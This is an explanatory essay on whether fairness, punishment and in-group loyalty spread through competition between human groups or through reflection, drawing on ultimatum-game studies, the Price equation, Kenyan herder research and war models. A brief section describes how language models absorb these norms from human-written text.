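# Human norms shaped by competition between groups, and what AI systems inherit of them

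## What does it mean to say that a norm came from group competition and not from reflection?

A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and maintain by approving of those who follow it and penalising those who break it. Some norms are also laws, but most are unwritten, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation or what counts as an insulting offer. People learn them young and seldom ask where they came from. One explanation from anthropology and economics is that certain norms are common today because groups that held them outcompeted groups that did not. This also matters for artificial intelligence because language models learn from text written by people who live under those norms.

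Economists use the ultimatum game to study the norm of refusing unfair offers from strangers. Two anonymous players play once for a sum of money, the stake. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of it. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. With a stake of 100 and an offer of 10, accepting gives the proposer 90 and the responder 10. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

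Many people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, even though doing so leaves them with nothing. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game in 15 populations on five continents with a day's local wage as the stake, and 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of a tenth of it.

Two accounts could explain why people refuse unfair offers. On the first, communities whose members refused such offers had fairer dealings and more trade, so they grew, absorbed their neighbours or attracted imitators, and people today simply inherited the habit. On the second, people have thought about unfair offers, concluded that nobody should reward greed, and would stand by that conclusion if challenged. Both accounts could be true, since people can inherit a habit and also endorse it when they think about it.

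The habit varies widely. In five of the populations fewer than 15% refused the low offer, and in four more than 60% did. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) reports that over 70% of American adults refused it, compared with 15% of Fijian villagers. In interviews afterwards, people in both places said that the proposer should give half, but the Fijians did not think it appropriate to refuse and did not even report wanting to punish. So "half is fair" and "refuse much less than half" are different norms, and a community can hold one without the other.

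### Three more games

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the option to refuse. One player divides the stake and the other must accept the division, so a player who offers 10 out of 100 always keeps 90. A player who cared only about money would give nothing. Players in the ultimatum game may make an offer out of fairness or fear of refusal, but the dictator game removes the second motive.

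The third-party punishment game adds an observer, who receives half as much as the stake. In Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, the observer could give up a fifth of that money to punish the divider, who would then lose three times the amount given up. The observer had to decide whether to punish each possible offer before hearing the real one. Suppose the stake is 100 and the divider offers 10, leaving 90 for the divider, 10 for the recipient and 50 for the observer. If the observer pays 10 to punish, the divider ends up with 60, the recipient with 10 and the observer with 40. The recipient gains nothing and the observer loses money, so an observer who wanted only to maximise their own money would never punish.

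In the public goods game, which models contributions to a common project, each of *n* players gets some money and puts any part of it in a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m*, which is more than 1 and less than *n*, and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Players therefore get back only *m*/*n*, which is less than 1, for each unit they put in. With four players, 20 each and a doubled pot, everyone ends with 40 if all contribute everything. If one player keeps the 20, that player ends with 50 and the others with 30. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. Economists call a player who holds back a free-rider. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, found that cooperation flourished when players could pay to punish free-riders and broke down when they could not.

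The games use money and anonymity so that players, who know nothing about each other's family, rank or reputation, have to rely on whatever their community expects in dealings with people outside lasting relationships. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not believe they are anonymous, or may be thinking about what the experimenter will think of them.

The games can also miss how a community enforces its rules. In the Fijian village that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, a family broke a norm by working on Sundays. While they were away, someone stole their cooking pots and crops, and one night someone set fire to one of their fields. The village would have tracked the culprit down if the family had been in good standing, but people let it go. Nobody gave anything up to punish the family, and the thief gained from it, so a village that enforces its norms quite fiercely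 looks lenient in an ultimatum game, where punishing someone means giving up money.

### Norms and competition between groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines a norm as any rule of a group that marks out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Sanctions for breaking one range from a disapproving look to violence. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth is a habit rather than a norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. A norm can hold even where people are rarely seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving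 Ik hunters hunted alone to avoid sharing the kill, which makes sense only if the sharing rule was still in force.

Many norms arise unplanned as people deal with one another, much as a grammar does. A norm may keep the peace or make bargaining easier even if it didn't arise for that reason, so its usefulness alone is not evidence that competition favoured it or that anyone chose it.

Cultural evolution is change over time in what the members of a population learn from one another, and it needs no genetic change. Researchers in this field assume that people learn values and motivations from others, as well as skills and beliefs, and that they selectively copy successful people, prestigious people and the majority. Henrich (2021), in *Game Theory in Cultural Evolution*, concludes from the field's mathematical models that punishment and reputation can keep almost any costly behaviour in place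 once it is common, whether or not it does anyone any good. Henrich's examples include foot-binding, and funeral rites in which mourners ate the brains of dead relatives and so spread a deadly disease.

If so many norms can be stable, something else has to explain why some are widespread and others rare. Competition between groups is one possible explanation, and researchers call the resulting spread of norms cultural group selection. Henrich and Muthukrishna name two others. Powerful people may push norms that suit them, such as low taxes for the rich, and some norms survive epidemics and other shocks better than others do. So a norm that did not come from reflection may have come from self-interested elites or luck rather than from competition between groups.

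War is the most familiar kind of competition: the winners displace the losers or absorb them, and the winners' rules go with them. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe four kinds that need no fighting:

- Communities copy groups that look successful or prestigious.
- Groups whose norms favour large families grow faster. Nineteenth-century Mormons are the example.
- Migrants move to more prosperous places, where they, and especially their descendants, usually adopt the local customs.
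- In harsh environments, groups that share food come through a drought that finishes off groups that do not, and the two may never meet.

None of these requires anyone to examine the norm and judge it good. Copying comes closest, but a community that imitates a richer neighbour has judged the neighbour as a whole without assessing each custom, so it may adopt customs that had nothing to do with the neighbour's wealth.

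### Considered values

The standard account of testing a moral view by reflection comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls began with considered judgments, the ones people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Poor information undermines the ability, fear or anger undermines the opportunity, and a personal stake in the answer can undermine the desire. An angry responder in an ultimatum game, with money at stake, is therefore poorly placed to make a considered judgment.

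The person then looks for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where the two conflict, the person may drop a principle because it gives an intolerable answer in some case, or give up a judgment because it clashes with a principle that seems better supported. When principles and judgments agree, the person has reached reflective equilibrium. The narrow version only makes existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls later described a full version, in which everyone's wide reflection supports the same conception of justice.

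A considered value is one that a person or group would still hold after informed reflection on it and on its rivals. This standard is hypothetical, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever survey all the principles and arguments. Two careful people may also reach different conclusions, so anyone who claims that a norm is endorsed needs to say by whom. Reflection also has to start from judgments people already have, and competition may have helped form those judgments. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that every judgment is open to revision, including in light of evidence about its own history. Reflection is therefore a real test of a norm, but hardly one that is independent of the competition that may have shaped it.

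### Origin and endorsement

Where a norm came from and whether people would endorse it are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

| | Endorsed on reflection | Rejected on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread by competition between groups** | Dealing fairly with strangers in trade | Treating raids on outsiders as acceptable |
| **Adopted through deliberation** | Not smoking around others without asking | National prohibition of alcohol in the United States |

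Fair dealing is in the top row because Henrich and colleagues hypothesize that societies prospered and spread when their norms let strangers trade safely. Few people who thought about fair dealing would want to give it up. The raiding norm comes from the Turkana, herders in Kenya. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that the Turkana thought it wrong to raid other Turkana, even distant ones, but not surrounding peoples, and that they sometimes saw harming other tribes as good. Putting this norm under "rejected" is a judgement, not based on a survey of herders, about what people would conclude if they considered the victims' side fairly.

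The smoking norm changed within a few decades, as evidence about second-hand smoke accumulated and health campaigners and legislators argued for restrictions. Prohibition also followed long public argument, but it did not last. The states ratified it as a constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, after more than a decade of smuggling and evasion. It was a law and not an informal norm, but its supporters meant it to change what Americans found acceptable.

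Real cases can fit more than one row. The US Constitution had a highly deliberate origin, since delegates argued over it clause by clause. Other countries then copied it as the United States rose to prominence, which Henrich and Muthukrishna count as competition between groups. Saying that a norm "came from group competition" describes how it became common, not how it was invented. But reflection can also help a norm spread. Henrich and colleagues list far-sighted decisions by leaders as one way this happens, along with conquest and imitation. Whether a competitive origin should lower anyone's confidence in a norm is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name "debunking arguments".

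It is hard to say whether the norm of refusing unfair offers came from group competition or from reflection. If people refuse because of a value they have thought about, they should at least still refuse after a pause, and two experiments disagree on whether they do. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 Maastricht students play an ultimatum game over 10 euros. Some responders decided on the spot. Others saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire and then decided. Nobody accepted 1 euro on the spot, but 66% accepted it after the wait. For 2 euros, acceptance was 16% on the spot and 75% after the wait.

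*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger online experiment, with 1,250 participants, in which responders got an unannounced chance to change their minds after 24 hours. When the payment was in cash, refusals of an 8:2 split fell only slightly, from 42.6% to 39.4% (40 people to 37). They fell from 27.7% to 20.5% when the payment was in tickets for a lottery with 500-euro prizes.

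Part of the gap may exist because the online responders had already committed themselves once and may have wanted to be consistent, whereas the Maastricht students who were made to wait had not yet decided anything. Even so, a pause falls well short of reflection in Rawls's sense, because nobody offered these players a new argument or a rival principle, and they still had money at stake. Refusal probably comes partly from temper and partly from conviction, and neither experiment can show how much comes from each.

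### What a language model learns

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, much of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuations more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves as an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding responses that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly.

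AI systems first acquire norms in pretraining. A model that predicts well how a story about a greedy business partner continues, or what an advice columnist tells the person he cheated, has learned that people resent a 90/10 split and sometimes walk away from it. The training text often includes a justification for the norm too, but that doesn't establish why people hold it, because people can give excellent reasons for a custom they inherited. A chronicle that praises loyalty in war and an essay that defends loyalty after weighing the objections can both make a model more likely to produce the same continuation. Post-training involves deliberate choices about how the model should behave, but the people who make those choices also grew up with norms whose history they mostly don't know.

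## How does competition between groups spread a norm, and how could we tell?

Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) defends an updated version, in which the competing groups differ a lot in their customs but very little in their genes. For competition to spread a norm this way, people must pass norms on fairly reliably, groups must differ in their norms, and those differences must affect which groups succeed. Richerson and colleagues accept that if any of these conditions fails, something else has to explain human cooperation.

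### How groups stay different

Migration is the main process that reduces genetic differences between groups. People who move to a neighbouring group and have children there pass on their genes, so after enough generations the two groups are genetically very similar. Selfish people can also join a helpful group, live off it and have more children than its other members. According to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, competition between genetically different groups is therefore unlikely to have played a major part in human evolution.

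A group's customs can survive migration because migrants can adopt the customs of the group they join. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, describe herders in northern Kenya among whom a bride takes on her husband's clan identity. If migrants keep their old customs, migration reduces the cultural differences between groups, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out.

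Sanctions give migrants and locals alike a reason to follow the local rule. Turkana warriors who show cowardice on a cattle raid can expect a beating and a fine from men of their own age group, and perhaps less help when they need it. Sanctions may do more than copying the majority to keep groups' customs different. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* presents a model in which people everywhere share biases that would slowly make their customs more alike. The model predicts that groups stay different if their members reinforce the local norm, but not through conformity alone.

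Sanctions also allow neighbouring groups to settle on different norms, each of them stable. Handley and Mathew imagine two populations of herders, X and Y. In X, nobody may steal livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, while in Y the ban covers only relatives. A herder in Y who spares everyone's animals gains nothing, because the neighbours keep stealing and now also disapprove. The herder can benefit from X's rule only by moving to X, or if most of Y switches at the same time. Y can therefore keep its worse rule for a long time, even as it grows more slowly than X or loses people to X, though it may eventually copy X's rule.

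A successful group's norms can spread by conquest, faster growth, migration or imitation, and these paths leave different traces. In an example from *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, rival groups of lobster fishers can see the antenna of a boat radio and copy it, but a good bookkeeping system is hidden from them, so it might spread only because groups without one go out of business. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* notes that a trait people copy can spread like a virus, so imitation is weaker evidence than group failure that a norm helped anyone.

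### A costly norm can spread while losing ground in every group

A norm can spread without group competition if it benefits each person who follows it. A norm that benefits the group but leaves the person who follows it worse off is harder to explain. An example is contributing to a project that everyone can enjoy whether or not they contribute. In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price devised an equation that shows when such behaviour can increase.

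Take a population divided into groups of equal size. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group and *w* the group's average payoff, and let *P* and *W* be the same quantities for the whole population. Payoff here stands for whatever determines how many people carry on a person's behaviour in the next generation, whether as children or as imitators. The change in the overall share of cooperators is then

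Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *W* + Average(*w* × Δ*p*) / *W*

The covariance term is the between-group part, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher payoffs. The within-group term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups with higher payoffs. It is negative when cooperators do worse than the non-cooperators in their group.

Suppose each person gets 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in their group, minus 1 if they cooperate. The table shows two pairs of groups over one generation.

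| | Cooperators before | Cooperator's payoff | Non-cooperator's payoff | Average payoff | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 13 | 14 | 13.2 | 78.8% |
| Group B | 20% | 10 | 11 | 10.8 | 18.5% |
| **A and B together** | 50% | | | 12 | **51.7%** |
| Group C | 60% | 12 | 13 | 12.4 | 58.1% |
| Group D | 40% | 11 | 12 | 11.6 | 37.9% |
| **C and D together** | 50% | | | 12 | **48.3%** |

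The share of cooperators falls in all four groups, because a non-cooperator always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. But it rises in A and B combined, because A, where most members cooperate, has the higher average payoff and grows from 50% to 55% of their combined population. In the Price equation, the between-group term adds 3 percentage points and the within-group term subtracts 1.3. Groups C and D are too alike for differences in their growth to offset the decline within them. Their between-group term adds only 0.3 points, and their within-group term subtracts 2.

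How different do the groups have to be? Write *b* for the benefit (5 in the example) and *c* for the cost (1).

- A group's average payoff is 10 + (*b* − *c*)*p*. The covariance between payoff and cooperation is therefore (*b* − *c*)*V*, where *V* is the variance of *p* between groups.
- Inside a group, a cooperator earns *c*(1 − *p*) less than the group's average. This makes *w* × Δ*p* equal to −*c* × *p*(1 − *p*).
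- The total variance in whether people cooperate is *P*(1 − *P*). It is the sum of *V* and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) inside the groups.
- Cultural F_ST is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so it equals *V* divided by *P*(1 − *P*).

Putting these into the Price equation gives

*W* × Δ*P* = *P*(1 − *P*) × (*b* × F_ST − *c*)

Cooperation therefore increases when F_ST is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in the example. For groups A and B, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36 and cooperation spreads. For C and D the figures are 0.01 and 0.25, so F_ST is 0.04 and cooperation declines.

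The increase in A and B would not last. Cooperation keeps falling inside group A, and once A has crowded out B, competition between them can no longer offset that decline. For cooperation to persist, something has to keep restoring the differences between groups or stop the decline inside them. Sanctions can stop the decline. If the members of A fined each non-cooperator 2, members would do better by cooperating, and the norm would hold there. Competition would then select among norms that are each stable within their own group. The condition that F_ST exceed *c*/*b* would no longer apply in this form, because following the norm would no longer leave a member worse off. Handley and Mathew consider this version, taking sanctions as given and asking which rules the sanctions come to support.

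The calculation also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours, and a cooperative group gains little if its neighbours are cooperative too. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, this kind of obstacle, a cancellation effect at the group level, makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, but not impossible.

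### Herders in northern Kenya

Handley and Mathew tested a prediction of the theory among the Turkana and three neighbouring peoples, the Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who all compete for pasture and water. If group competition shaped their norms about whom to help, people should feel most obliged to help those who are culturally like them, even if they have never met.

The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about right conduct in areas such as family life, crime and raiding. They used the answers to calculate F_ST for each pair of groups. They also read the participants 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan of the same people, or a neighbouring people. The participants said whether the character had acted rightly.

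F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and between the territorial sections of the Turkana. Under the condition derived above, a costly norm with an F_ST of 0.215 could spread if its benefit were about five times its cost, while at 0.087 the benefit would have to be more than eleven times the cost. Genetic differences between groups are much smaller. In a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Handley and Mathew cite for comparison, the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002, which would require a benefit 500 times the cost. These ratios are rough guides, since the Kenyan figures are averages over 49 norms, many of which cost their followers nothing.

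People were less likely to approve of helping when F_ST between the two groups was higher. An increase from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of approval. When Handley and Mathew calculated F_ST separately for five kinds of norm, differences in raiding norms had by far the strongest effect. Differences in cultural markers, the conventions that show which group a person belongs to, had a weaker effect, and the other three kinds had no significant effect. They read the raiding result as support for group competition, because raids decide who gets animals and grazing land, but they acknowledge that they could not have predicted it.

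The statistical result is less decisive than it looks. Cultural difference and geographic distance were so closely correlated, at 0.93, that it is hard to say that one matters and the other does not. The correlation with distance was lower for raiding norms, at 0.63, which helps somewhat. A more serious limitation is that the analysis assigned the same F_ST value, the average of the six pairs, to everyone who heard about a stranger from an unnamed neighbouring people. It therefore largely compares how people treat their own ethnic group with how they treat others, and many theories predict that people will favour their own.

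The raiding norms are harder for other theories to explain. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know the danger, and elders occasionally try to negotiate peace. Yet the Turkana still ban raids only against other Turkana, a group of nearly a million people, most of whom any one herder will never meet. The theory of cultural group selection predicts that such a rule will stop at the edge of the competing group.

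The Rendille are an exception. Members of both Rendille clans approved of helping the Samburu more often than helping the other Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu, so Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm by deliberating about their situation. The Borana were also unusually willing to help outsiders. Handley and Mathew connect this with the influence of Islam and its wider ethic of giving, which could mean that the competing groups are sometimes religions.

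### How long group extinction takes

Norms spread slowly if they spread only when groups die out. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the standard estimate from ethnographers' records of New Guinea in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). Turchin gives their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared every 25-year generation. Across the New Guinean peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

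Soltis and colleagues estimated from such rates that a norm that benefits groups would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that clans with a certain norm never die out, that 16.7% of the clans without it die out in each generation, and that surviving clans of both kinds split to replace them. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a fifth per generation. The norm would spread from 10% of clans to 90% in 24 generations, or 600 years. If the norm only halved a clan's risk of extinction, this would take nearly twice as long.

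Even this may be optimistic, because the groups that often die out may be too alike for their deaths to change much, and groups that differ enough seldom die out. Turchin points out that New Guinean clans often died out but whole cultural groups rarely did. When an Enga clan breaks up and its members join other Enga clans, they probably find much the same norms there. The Kenyan figures suggest a similar problem, since clans differed from one another far less than peoples did.

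Extinction therefore cannot explain norms that changed within a few generations, such as those about smoking. Imitation and migration could spread norms much faster, because neither requires a group to die out.

### Competition between firms

Companies form, fail and copy one another much faster than clans do, and their employees have to cooperate, so Francois and colleagues used companies to look for the effects of group competition today. They measured cooperative norms indirectly, by asking whether people think others can generally be trusted.

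In a 2004 survey of American workers, trust was higher in more competitive industries. When the share of an industry's sales outside its 50 largest firms was 10 percentage points higher, the share of its workers who said that people can usually be trusted was about 2 percentage points higher. This correlation could have many causes, so the researchers also studied a change in banking law. From the 1970s onward, American states allowed banks from other states to operate there, each state at a different time. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust in a state began to rise about four years after the change and then grew by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year. In German data that followed the same people over time, trust rose among those who moved to more competitive industries and fell among those who moved to less competitive ones.

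The researchers also ran a public goods game in Paris. Participants played 19 rounds in pairs, with a new partner and 10 euros each round. The experimenter increased each pair's shared pot by half. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it was at least as large as a rival pair's. The median contribution in the ordinary game started at around 2 euros and fell below 1. With competition, it soon rose above 6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of the players who had faced competition said people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others.

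But the rules of the competitive game made contributing more profitable. In the ordinary game, someone whose partner puts in all 10 euros ends with 15 by doing the same and 17.50 by putting in nothing. In the competitive game, if everyone else puts in everything, a player who puts in nothing makes the pair lose to its rivals and ends with 10. The psychologist Oliver Scott Curry raised this objection in an exchange quoted in Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018). He argued that nearly every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when they gain more from it. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar experiment and gives much the same explanation for the rise in cooperation, which is that rivalry between groups aligns individual and group interests.

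Tim Waring, who studies cultural evolution, replied to Curry that competition can act on groups' behaviour quickly because people learn that behaviour from one another. Some of the Paris results fit this. Players became more trusting after seeing high contributions, regardless of whether these came from partners and raised the players' own earnings or came from rivals and lowered them, so the players seem to have been learning what other people are like.

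Curry's objection is still the stronger argument about selection. The researchers did not show that low-trust firms closed more often, or that other firms copied the norms of high-trust firms. They did show that rivalry between groups can make people more cooperative and trusting within a few years or a single session. Competition may shape norms this way, but people are responding to their circumstances, and no group has to replace or imitate another.

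### Rival explanations

Everyone in this debate accepts that people help relatives, return favours and guard their reputations, but Richerson and colleagues doubt that these habits are enough to explain cooperation in societies of thousands or millions. Some evolutionary biologists have dismissed cultural group selection as an unsupported conjecture or a confusion about words, and the psychologists Steven Pinker and John Tooby doubt that culture evolves in a Darwinian way. The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith is more sympathetic but thinks the theory needs more development and much more evidence. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much group competition contributed compared with other processes, most of which could operate alongside it.

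One rival explanation is that kindness to strangers is misapplied reciprocity. Tooby, Leda Cosmides and their colleagues argue that human social instincts evolved in small communities, where people could expect to meet almost anyone again. Helping someone they would never see again lost them less than turning away a future partner. If a favour uses 1 unit of resources and a lasting relationship brings in 20, helping is worthwhile even when the chance of meeting again is only 10%, because the expected gain is 2. People who give money away in anonymous games may be following feelings that never adapted to anonymity.

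Handley and Mathew reply that familiarity should depend on distance, which had no significant effect on cooperation in their study. This is weak evidence because distance and culture were so closely correlated. A better reply is that these instincts, if all humans share them, cannot alone explain why most American adults refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game while most Fijian villagers accept it. Defenders of the theory would have to show that the two environments bring out different responses from the same instincts.

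Partner choice is another possible explanation. People who can choose whom to deal with will avoid cheats and seek out those who treat them well, so fairness can benefit the individual even if groups never compete. Partner choice could also explain some punishment. *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki, 2017) cites evidence that people prefer partners who join in punishing wrongdoers, because they take it as a sign that those partners will cooperate later. The explanation works well for traders in a small town but less well for someone passing through, whom nobody knows or will see again. In the Kenyan stories, people were least willing to approve of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money, which Handley and Mathew take to mean that such trust needs repeated dealings. Partner choice may well explain norms about that kind of trust, while group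 competition is more plausible for rules about brief encounters.

Other researchers think that differences in cooperation reflect where and how people live. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace made this case in 2011, in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, after studying 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a single people in India. Using a public goods game and a task in which villagers divided salt, they found differences between villages about as large as those earlier studies had found between societies. Demographic factors explained a significant part of the variation. A study that visits only one village in each society therefore can't safely attribute the differences it finds to culture.

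Handley and Mathew's design partly addresses this objection, because they sampled several clans from each people and three territorial sections of the Turkana. Communities of the same people gave much more similar answers than communities of different peoples. But Handley and Mathew measured agreement with statements about norms, while Lamba and Mace measured what people did with money and salt. Villages could agree about what is right and still behave differently because one is poorer, larger or more recently settled.

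Singh and colleagues offer the most direct challenge because they address where rules come from. In the models where almost any norm can be stable, people enforce whatever norm is already in place, whether or not it benefits them. Singh and colleagues assume instead that people try to enforce rules that serve their own interests, and that some people have more power to do so than others. The content of a rule should then depend on who has power and how far their interests overlap with everyone else's.

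They support this with cases in which the rules depended on who held power. On merchant ships, where the law let captains use force, the rules favoured captains. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly and had no legal captain to fear, adopted more democratic rules and shared their plunder. In highland Burma, Kachin villagers under a powerful chief owed him a hind leg of each four-footed animal they killed, while villagers in more equal communities owed their headmen nothing. Self-interest can also produce rules that help everyone. After a dispute about a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody could take a horse without asking and that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped. The rule reduced conflict, and it could spread without any rival group disappearing.

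Handley and Mathew answer that people looking after their own interests would have ended the raids, because the raids kill so many men and neighbouring peoples could share pasture. This answer is incomplete because successful raiders come home with livestock, so some people who uphold the norm may profit from it even though the community as a whole suffers. To settle this, researchers would need to know who enforces the raiding norms and whether those people gain. Handley and Mathew also concede that they cannot tell from their data which norms group competition spread directly and which norms people made themselves, using a psychology that earlier group competition had shaped.

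Self-interest can also produce rules that competition between groups then spreads. Singh and colleagues describe the reforms of Shang Yang, a statesman in the Chinese state of Qin, which weakened the old aristocracy and benefited a rising class of landlords. The reforms also let Qin mobilise its resources as never before, and historians think they helped it conquer its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire. Qin's conquests spread the new rules. In other cases self-interest stops a useful practice from spreading. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia blocked railways and factories, which had strengthened other countries, because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against him.

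Imitation is ambiguous for the same reason. After Reconstruction, the period that followed the American Civil War, southern states copied segregation laws from one another until the laws were common across the region. Legislators copied them to keep power over Black Americans, and the spread of the laws is no evidence that they made the states more successful. Researchers who looked only at the pattern of spread might still mistake it for group selection.

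### What would count as evidence

To attribute a norm to group competition, researchers would need most of the following:

- **Lasting differences.** Groups differ in the norm itself, and the difference survives migration between them. To show this, researchers have to sample several communities in each group.
- **Similar conditions.** The difference remains when they compare groups with similar wealth, population and environment.
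- **Success that follows the norm.** Groups that already had the norm later grew, won wars, attracted migrants or found imitators more often than groups without it. Records of which groups died out are not enough if nobody recorded their norms.
- **A causal link.** The norm contributed to that success and did not merely accompany other advantages, such as better weapons or land.
- **A matching boundary.** The norm protects or benefits people up to the edge of the competing group and weakens beyond it, as the Turkana rule against raiding does.
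- **No sufficient explanation inside the group.** The norm's spread does not simply follow the interests of those who enforce it, and there is no record of people adopting it after deliberation, as Rendille elders may have done with the Samburu.

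## Did war produce loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others?

War is the form of group competition in which loyalty should matter most, because a side whose members run away will probably lose. But loyalty to one group doesn't require hostility to another. Someone can share food with neighbours and defend them against raiders, and still trade happily with the people across the river. Parochialism lies between loyalty and hostility. It means helping or trusting members of one's own group more than outsiders, without necessarily wishing outsiders harm.

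### A model in which altruism and hostility spread together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates foragers who inherit from their parents whether they are altruistic and whether they are hostile to outsiders. Only altruists contribute to a common pot. Hostile people miss out on the gains that tolerant people get from peaceful contact with outsiders. Only people who are both hostile and altruistic fight, because non-altruists won't risk death for the group.

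Altruism and hostility to outsiders both lower a person's own payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pot shared by all 26 members of the group's current generation, so less than 0.001 comes back to the altruist. A tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of a neighbouring group, or up to 0.026, provided the groups meet peacefully. Tolerant non-altruists therefore do best within any group.

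Each group meets one other group per generation. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other, so two groups that are each half tolerant meet peacefully 25% of the time. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, so if one group has 60% fighters and the other 40%, their hostile meetings lead to war 20% of the time. When they go to war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's survivors die too, and the winners' children take their places. Otherwise the war is a draw.

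In Choi and Bowles's model, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders spreads alone. Hostile non-altruists give up the gains from contact with other groups and provoke conflicts that they will not fight in. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but group sizes are fixed, so a rich group can grow only by conquest. When both traits are common, groups with many fighters replace groups with few.

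The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4% of people are fighters and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds are fighters and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Shifts from peace to war are rare but can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Even in the warlike state, a fighter would leave more children by giving up fighting. The trait survives because a victory won through a fighter's sacrifice mostly benefits other fighters. This is because evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many fighters mostly fight groups with few.

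Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence for the genes their model assumes. They add that any conclusions about people today would have to account for learning, since teaching can redirect or override hostility. The simulated fighters also don't follow a norm, because nobody in the model expects courage or punishes cowards. Punishment of the kind Turkana warriors use against cowards would make staying at home less attractive, so loyalty may have been easier to sustain in real groups than in the model.

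### How common was prehistoric war?

In the model's warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with Bowles's estimate for early humans, published a year earlier, which was more than three times as high. If that estimate is even roughly right, the model does not need an implausible amount of war.

In *The Evolution of Peace* (2022), the anthropologist Luke Glowacki reviews an old dispute over how long humans have waged war. One side holds that lethal hostility between groups existed through most of human evolution. The other holds that peace goes far back and that war arrived recently, with agriculture and more complex societies.

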